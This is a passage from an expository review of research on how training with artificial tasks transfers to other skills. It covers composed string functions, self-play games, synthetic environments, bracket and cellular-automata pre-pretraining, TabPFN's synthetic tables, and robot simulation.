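An artificial task allows a cleaner test because researchers can control what the model knew beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of functions that change strings of letters. One function might reverse a word and another might double its last letter, so applying both to "cat" gives "tac" and then "tacc". After the model had learned the single functions, they trained it by trial and error on pairs of them.

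The model learned to apply pairs of functions that it had never seen together, and then chains of more than two. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. By analogy, practice on the word problems about apples might help a model plan a schedule if it can already check a single constraint and only has trouble combining several.

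The choice of practice problems mattered. When the model trained by trial and error on single functions only, it became very good at those but still could not combine them. Yuan and colleagues also think that pass@k has misled other researchers. They think trial and error seems to add nothing when the original model can already solve most of the test problems if given many attempts, because little is left to learn.

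A result from mathematics in *OMEGA* (2025) fits this account. Models trained by trial and error on separate skills often scored above 69% on those skills but usually failed on problems that needed two of them together. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. It therefore advises developers to favour long problems with checkable steps over isolated drills.

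*Select and Improve* (2026) contradicts Yuan and colleagues on one point. Its models had already learned the separate operations, but trial-and-error training on chains of three to five operations improved them only if they had first learned to imitate some worked examples with two. The difference may come from the difficulty of the first training problems. A model that has never combined operations will occasionally get a pair right by luck but hardly ever a chain of five, and without a success it receives no useful signal. If that is the reason, gradually increasing the difficulty could replace the worked examples.

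### From simple games to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between tasks that have much less in common. They had language models play three games against themselves, then measured the models' scores on mathematics and science tests. The games were tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. The rules determine the winner of each game, so the researchers needed no human solutions.

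A single model plays both sides, and one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the researchers compared each result with a running average for the same game and side. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning, and their scores on the reasoning tests fell.

For comparison, the team also had models imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table shows the average over eight tests, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge:

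| Starting model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The large gains in mathematics from playing tic-tac-toe and poker, such as the ten-point gain, all went to base models, which have had little or no training after pretraining. The last two models, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. The games therefore seem to have taught the base models mostly what ordinary later training teaches, such as working step by step and finishing with a clear answer.

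The choice of opponent mattered, so practice in writing answers does not fully explain the improvement. Models that played against random moves did not improve. Those that played against a fixed model from Google improved at first, then learned to exploit its weaknesses and gained less in mathematics. In self-play, the opponent gets stronger along with the model, so the model must keep finding better moves.

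Liu and colleagues suggest that particular reasoning habits carried over from the games to mathematics. One is case-by-case analysis, as when a poker player with a jack who faces a bet compares folding, which loses one chip, with calling, which loses two. GPT-4.1 labelled the models' reasoning and found this habit in 72% of games late in training and 71% of solutions to mathematics problems. It found expected-value calculations in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The models used both habits in both places, but they may not have learned them from the games, since mathematical writing on the web is full of case-by-case analysis.

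Adding more games helped only a little. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4 after playing only poker, 1.1 points less than with all three games. Three games may be too few to show how much variety can help.

### The number and variety of environments

Later studies used hundreds of environments instead of three games. An environment consists of a task, a set of possible actions and a program that checks the result. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 environments that a language model wrote as working software with databases. The model being trained has to complete tasks by calling the software's functions.

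Training on 10 of these environments made the model much worse on outside tests. Training on 100 improved it considerably, and training on 526 improved it further. The model trained on only 10 probably got worse because it learned their quirks. But the whole collection has about ten tasks per environment, so the smallest run probably also had very few tasks, and the experiment can't separate the effect of few environments from the effect of few tasks.

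In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple trained 849 models of four sizes, independently varying the number of tasks, the variety of tools and the variety of databases. As the amount of training data grew, adding new tools and databases helped more than adding tasks, and making the tasks more complex also became more valuable. In four outside tests, the resulting models did better than models trained on earlier synthetic collections. Those tests also involved using tools, so they show transfer to unfamiliar software but not to a different kind of work.

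*RLVE* (2025) covers a wider range, with 400 environments in which a program can generate problems and check the answers. Models that trained on more environments did consistently better on environments they had not trained on. Training on all 400 also improved results on six outside tests of mathematics, programming and logic. Each environment makes its problems harder as the model improves, because a model learns nothing once every attempt succeeds. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), learning stops in this way when accuracy passes 90%. Expert engineers did most of the work of building the environments, so the approach still needs human labour, in engineering rather than writing.

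In programming, variety seems able to make up for a smaller amount of data. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic ones from four environments. In one environment the model predicts a program's output, and in another it infers the input from the output. Training on the synthetic problems led to better results in mathematics, which neither collection contained, and to more contest problems solved within ten attempts. This is one of the few direct comparisons in which training on synthetic problems transferred better than training on human-written ones, although it used only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

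Other claims about scaling are based on easier tests. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports an experiment in which the model improved steadily as the number of artificial apps in training rose from 240 to 969, and concludes that the model was mastering the logic of such apps. The 149 test apps came from the same generator as the training apps, so the result shows only the first level of generalisation, to unseen items from the same source.

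Adding environments also brings diminishing returns. The survey describes a collection of over 45,000 software environments. Performance on repairing real programs rose with the logarithm of the number used in training, so doubling from 20,000 environments to 40,000 would help only as much as doubling from 1,000 to 2,000. Developers can generate environments cheaply, but they would need to keep finding new kinds, and a language model that writes environments may repeat itself, as one that writes textbooks does.

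### Unfamiliar games and the comparison with people

The strongest commercial models have had far more of this training than any model in these experiments. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well they handle unfamiliar tasks. People can solve all of the games. According to the foundation, the best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

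The September figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what information is available to the model. Much of the remaining gap to people therefore came from how the model kept track of earlier moves, and better software could close that part without further training.

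The test games are not public, so memorised solutions are an unlikely explanation for the rise. But the format has been known since March, and developers, who do not disclose their training data, could have built thousands of similar games for training. The improvement could also be due to more varied reinforcement learning in general or to better pretraining. Only these last two explanations would suggest that the models can handle unfamiliar kinds of games.

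In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that models generalise far worse than people do. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against a simple version of that claim, that models can't cope with unfamiliar games at all. They are less relevant to how much practice a model needs, which was also the point of his comparison between two students. A person can learn one of these games within a session, without first training on thousands of others. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the models trained on 51,200 samples of play to learn three very simple games, one of which most children master in an afternoon. Those models were small, and a larger one may learn faster. To show how much practice GPT-6 Astra needed, OpenAI would have to say how many similar games the model trained on, or train the same model without them and run the test again.

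## Training on simulated and rule-generated data

Text generated by a language model always depends partly on the human text that the model learned from. A program that prints nested brackets contains no human text, so if training on its output makes a model better at English, the improvement must be transfer. Such programs can also produce as much data as anyone wants at very little cost. For language, the gains from this kind of data are small, and researchers disagree about whether they last. For predicting values in tables and for some robot skills, artificial data has replaced most or all of the real training data.

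### A language of brackets

A simple program generates nested brackets by tossing a coin at each step to decide whether to open a bracket of a random type or close the most recent one still open. With three types, it might produce ([{}]). Linguists call this language k-Dyck, where k is the number of bracket types.

To predict what can follow ([{}, a model has to track which brackets are still open and in what order. Only the square bracket can be closed next, and the last symbol alone isn't enough to determine that. Similarly, a reader of "The keys that the man who called lost are here" has to match "lost" with "man" and "are" with "keys", across the words in between.

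Suppose there are 64 types of bracket, all equally common. A model that has learned only the frequencies of the 128 symbols has a loss of ln 128, or 4.85. A model that keeps track of the open brackets still can't foresee the coin toss or the type of a new bracket, but it can name every closing bracket. Leaving aside the moments when nothing is open, its loss is

ln 2 + ½ × ln 64 = 2.77.

The whole difference comes from remembering what is open.

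A variant called k-Shuffle Dyck lets brackets close in any order, as in ([{])}. Swiss German has sentences whose parts cross in this way.

### Brackets before English

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained models on such languages before training them on web text, a method called pre-pretraining. Their main experiments used a model with 160 million parameters and about 665 million tokens of web text. The best result came from pre-pretraining on about 30 million tokens of brackets, and training on too many brackets hurt performance.

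| First training data | Example | Effect on the later loss on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets | ([{])} | Largest improvement |
| Nested brackets, many types | ([{}]) | Larger improvement than from a warm-up on web text |
| Nested brackets, one type | ((())) | Improvement |
| A sequence and its copy | 123123 | No improvement at any amount |
| Random numbers | 7294 | Worse than no warm-up |

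The researchers also made imitations of the crossing-bracket data that matched its frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples but ignored the bracket rule. These helped less than the original data, so the rule itself contributed to the benefit.

To test whether the model reused what it had learned from brackets, the researchers identified the half of its attention heads, the components that let it draw on earlier tokens, that mattered most for predicting brackets. After the model had trained on English, they switched off the other half. This model predicted English better than one with a random half switched off, and better than one left with only the heads that mattered less for brackets. The heads that mattered most for brackets were therefore still important for predicting English, though the full model did better than any of the halved ones.

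In a larger test, the billion-parameter model matched the final loss of ordinary training with 1.10 billion tokens instead of 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. But 1.63 billion tokens is less than a tenth of the compute-optimal amount for a model of that size, so the advantage from the brackets might disappear with longer training.

### Cellular automata and longer training

Bracket sequences all follow the same rule, whereas *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a new rule for each sequence. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes at every step according to its neighbours. Here the grid is 12 by 12, each cell has one of ten possible values, and the rule is a small neural network with random parameters. The language model receives about 50 successive grids, cut into patches of four cells, and predicts the next patch.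 To do this well, it has to infer the rule from the earlier grids.

Researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of data generated by automata, then on 98 billion tokens of web text. Its perplexity was about 6% lower than that of a model trained without the automata data, and it learned 1.6 times as fast. In a smaller test, starting with automata data worked better than starting with ten times as many tokens of real text. Gains in reasoning were modest. On GSM8K, the share of problems that a 1.6-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

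Simpler programs have worked too. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models to sort lists, merge them or remove duplicates. After a small amount of this training, the models needed 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to reach the same loss as models trained without it. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model first trained on crossing brackets averaged 62.3 on ten tests after 63 billion tokens, while one trained without the brackets averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. If leading developers could save a quarter of their text this way, they would postpone the shortage by about four months. At 7 billion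 parameters the average gain was only 0.6 points, though this model trained on fewer tokens for its size.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that training on brackets gave no reliable gain on a test of grammar, although Hu and colleagues had suggested that it prepares a model for grammar. Yamaguchi's models improved at finding and repeating a list from earlier in a passage, and they gained most on tests that depend on the preceding passage. This suggests that training on brackets mainly teaches a model to retrieve information from earlier text.

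### A better baseline

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on these gains in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They repeated one of the automata experiments and at first found a similar improvement, with perplexity 5.4% lower. They then made the random starting values of the model's token representations smaller. This change alone improved the model trained without automata by 9.0%, and training on automata no longer made any difference.

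Lee and colleagues had tested a related explanation by giving a new model random parameters with the same statistics as those of a model trained on automata. This lowered perplexity only from 17.83 to 17.77, whereas training on automata lowered it to 16.32. Both results can be right, because a better starting point for ordinary training can make the benefit unnecessary even if copying the statistics doesn't reproduce it.

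Stern and colleagues also tested whether synthetic data helps when the amount of computation is fixed. In one experiment, they had 100 million tokens of web text and divided the computation between further passes through it and synthetic data. Every share they tried giving to brackets, automata or a third artificial language made the model worse at predicting web text. When text was plentiful, neither brackets nor automata gave a significant improvement, and after a run with 50 billion tokens the loss was very similar with and without them.

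This is the right comparison for a data shortage, but it stops before the shortage becomes severe. By the usual rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, the computation in the first experiment was enough for only two or three passes through the text. At that stage, repeated text is still nearly as good as fresh text. Synthetic data might compare better after 20 passes, when another pass helps much less.

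Synthetic data helped models that had 50 or 100 million tokens of text when it was added to the usual training without taking computation away from it. With a billion tokens and a good starting point, the benefit disappeared. Yamaguchi and colleagues report gains far beyond a billion tokens, but they measured test scores instead of loss and did not try other starting points. A lasting benefit for large models remains unproven until someone repeats their long runs with a better baseline.

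### Artificial tables

The most successful use of rule-generated data is in predicting missing values in tables. A hospital might have a table of 500 patients with their age, blood pressure and test results, and want to predict which new patients will develop a disease. An analyst would normally train a separate model for each table. TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is a single model that takes the 500 rows as input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training.

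The model learned this from about 130 million artificial tables, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026). The generator makes each one from a structural causal model, a network in which some quantities influence others:

1. It draws a random network of causes and effects.
2. It gives every connection a random rule, such as a small neural network or a decision tree.
3. It sends random numbers through the network and adds noise, once for each row.
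4. It picks some of the quantities as columns and another as the outcome, and discards the rest.
5. It turns some columns into categories and deletes some values, as in real records.

TabPFN then sees the outcomes for some rows and has to predict the others. Training pushes its predictions towards an ideal, which *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) writes as

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) × p(θ | D) dθ.

Here D is the set of complete rows, x is a new row and y is its outcome. Each θ is one process that could have produced the table. The formula averages the predictions of all the processes and gives more weight to those that fit the rows in D.

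Hollmann and colleagues found that TabPFN, which had never trained on a real table, predicted better than the best earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. For classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of those methods did after four hours of tuning. Of the four levels of generalisation, this is success on natural items of the same task, since TabPFN was also predicting a missing column in training.

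The formula also shows where the method should fail. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a process is proportional to how well it fits the rows multiplied by how often the generator produces it:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) × p(θ).

If the generator never produces a process, p(θ) is zero for that process, and the ideal predictor would give it no weight however many real rows it received. It would instead settle on the nearest process that the generator does produce. A trained network only approximates the ideal predictor, so it may do better or worse.

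Real lending data can differ from artificial tables. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its repayment records leave out everyone it turned down. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that a mismatch between real credit data and the artificial tables TabPFN was trained on can make its predictions less accurate and its stated probabilities less reliable.

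Developers can add such features to the generator. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) added selection effects, systematic gaps in the records and misleading shortcuts, while keeping the model and the amount of computation the same. Predictions on real tables improved considerably. Developers can also train on real data as well as artificial data. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) continued training the second version of TabPFN on real tables, and the result did better on 29 small tables, the kind TabPFN handles best. The artificial tables had therefore left out something useful even for tables of this kind.

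### Moving shapes

Video generated by simple programs can also replace some real video in training. In *Learning Video Representations without Natural Videos*, Yu, Chen and Gandelsman (2024) created a series of artificial video datasets, adding one property of real video at a time. They started with simple shapes, then made them move, accelerate and change form. A video model generally improved as its training clips gained these properties.

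The researchers tested the models on UCF101, a set of about 13,000 clips used to test how well models recognise human actions. Pretraining on artificial videos gave 97.2% of the improvement that pretraining on real videos did. When the researchers added pieces of real photographs to the artificial pretraining data, the model did better than one pretrained on real video on 11 of 14 distorted versions of the test.

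The real-video model in this comparison was pretrained only on UCF101's own clips, a tiny amount compared with the million hours of video used to pretrain V-JEPA 2. All the models also trained on labelled clips of people before the test. The experiment shows that a model can learn the basics of motion from moving shapes, but it might learn things from a much larger collection of real video that it can't learn from shapes.

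### Robots in simulation

Robots need artificial data more than language models do, because there is no internet-sized collection of recorded robot movements. Early simulators differed so much from reality that a robot that succeeded in simulation often failed in the laboratory. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and Berkeley addressed this with domain randomisation, which varies the simulation at random so that the real world falls within the range of variation covered in training. They trained a network to locate objects in crude simulated scenes with random colours, lighting and camera positions, and it could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

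OpenAI extended the idea to movement in 2019, with a robot hand that turned the faces of a Rubik's cube. The simulator varied quantities such as friction and the size of the cube, and widened their ranges as the hand improved. Training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. The real hand then completed the cube in 60% of attempts from a moderate scramble and in 20% from the hardest scrambles. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, so the hand had learned only to carry out the turns.

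Someone has to program each of these simulators, which is difficult for cloth, liquids or a cluttered kitchen. In *DreamGen* (2025), Nvidia researchers used a video generator instead. They adapted it to their robot with recordings of a person controlling the robot. They then gave it a picture of a scene and a written instruction, and it generated a video of the robot carrying out the task. A second model estimated which movements would have produced each change in the video. They trained the robot's controller on the videos together with these estimated movements.

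The humanoid robot's real recordings showed it only picking things up and putting them down. Training on the generated videos raised its average success at new actions, such as pouring, from 11.2% to 43.2% in the familiar room and from 0% to 28.5% in unfamiliar places. These rates are too low for a household robot, but nobody had demonstrated these actions on the robot.

Unlike brackets, DreamGen's data depend on recorded data. The video generator had already learned from people's videos what pouring looks like, so natural video accounts for much of the gain. The controller can also learn the generator's mistakes, and small video models often generate clips that break the laws of physics when the situation is unlike those in their training clips.

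Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a world that a user or a program can move around in. The world responds to each action and stays consistent for a few minutes. A developer could use Genie 3 to produce practice environments from written descriptions, without programming each one. DeepMind showed a software agent pursuing goals in these worlds, but its announcement gave no success rates for real robots trained in them.

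### What the generator has to contain

In the successful cases, the generator left out most of the real task's surface features but included relations that the task depends on. The simulated cube's appearance varied at random, so it did not have to look real, but it had to turn and slip roughly as a real one does. Lee and colleagues found something similar for automata. Automata that are hard to compress helped most with web text, which compresses to 60 to 70% of its size. More regular automata, which compress to between 30 and 40%, helped most with the code they used, which compresses to 32%.

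Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) strictly test this condition in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* using two nearly identical programs. Each program adds items to a memory and removes some of them, and the model has to list what is left. A stack removes the newest item, while a queue removes the oldest. If each program adds A and B, removes one item and then adds C, the stack contains A and C, and the queue contains B and C.

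The researchers trained small models on one of these tasks, then on web text and finally on questions that need several steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. In models with 135 million parameters, practice on the stack raised the score on one set of such questions by 3.9 points. Practice helped when each step depended on the previous answer, but did not consistently help when the model only had to compare separate facts. Practice on the queue left models worse at these multi-step questions than no practice, although they predicted web text about equally well.

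The result fits the condition only if a stack shares something with these questions that a queue lacks. That is plausible but would have been hard to predict, since the stack and queue tasks both require the model to track a changing memory.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' explanation has a similar problem. They conclude that a warm-up task helps if the model has to retrieve a particular earlier item. Copying a sequence requires this, but it did not help in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps copying is too easy, because the model can retrieve the item a fixed distance back, whatever that item is.

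Training models to remove duplicates from a list has produced opposite results. It helped Jiang and colleagues' models but lowered the average score of Yamaguchi and colleagues' models by 7.2 points. One possible reason is that the amount of artificial training differed. Jiang and colleagues needed only 0.1 to 0.3% as many artificial tokens as real ones, while Yamaguchi and colleagues spent 500 training steps on the artificial task and 10,000 on text.

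When a program generates tabular data, a developer can often see what is missing, such as the applicants a bank turned down, and add it. Nobody has a list of the structures in ordinary text to check a generator against, so for now a developer has to train a language model on a program's output to learn whether it helps.
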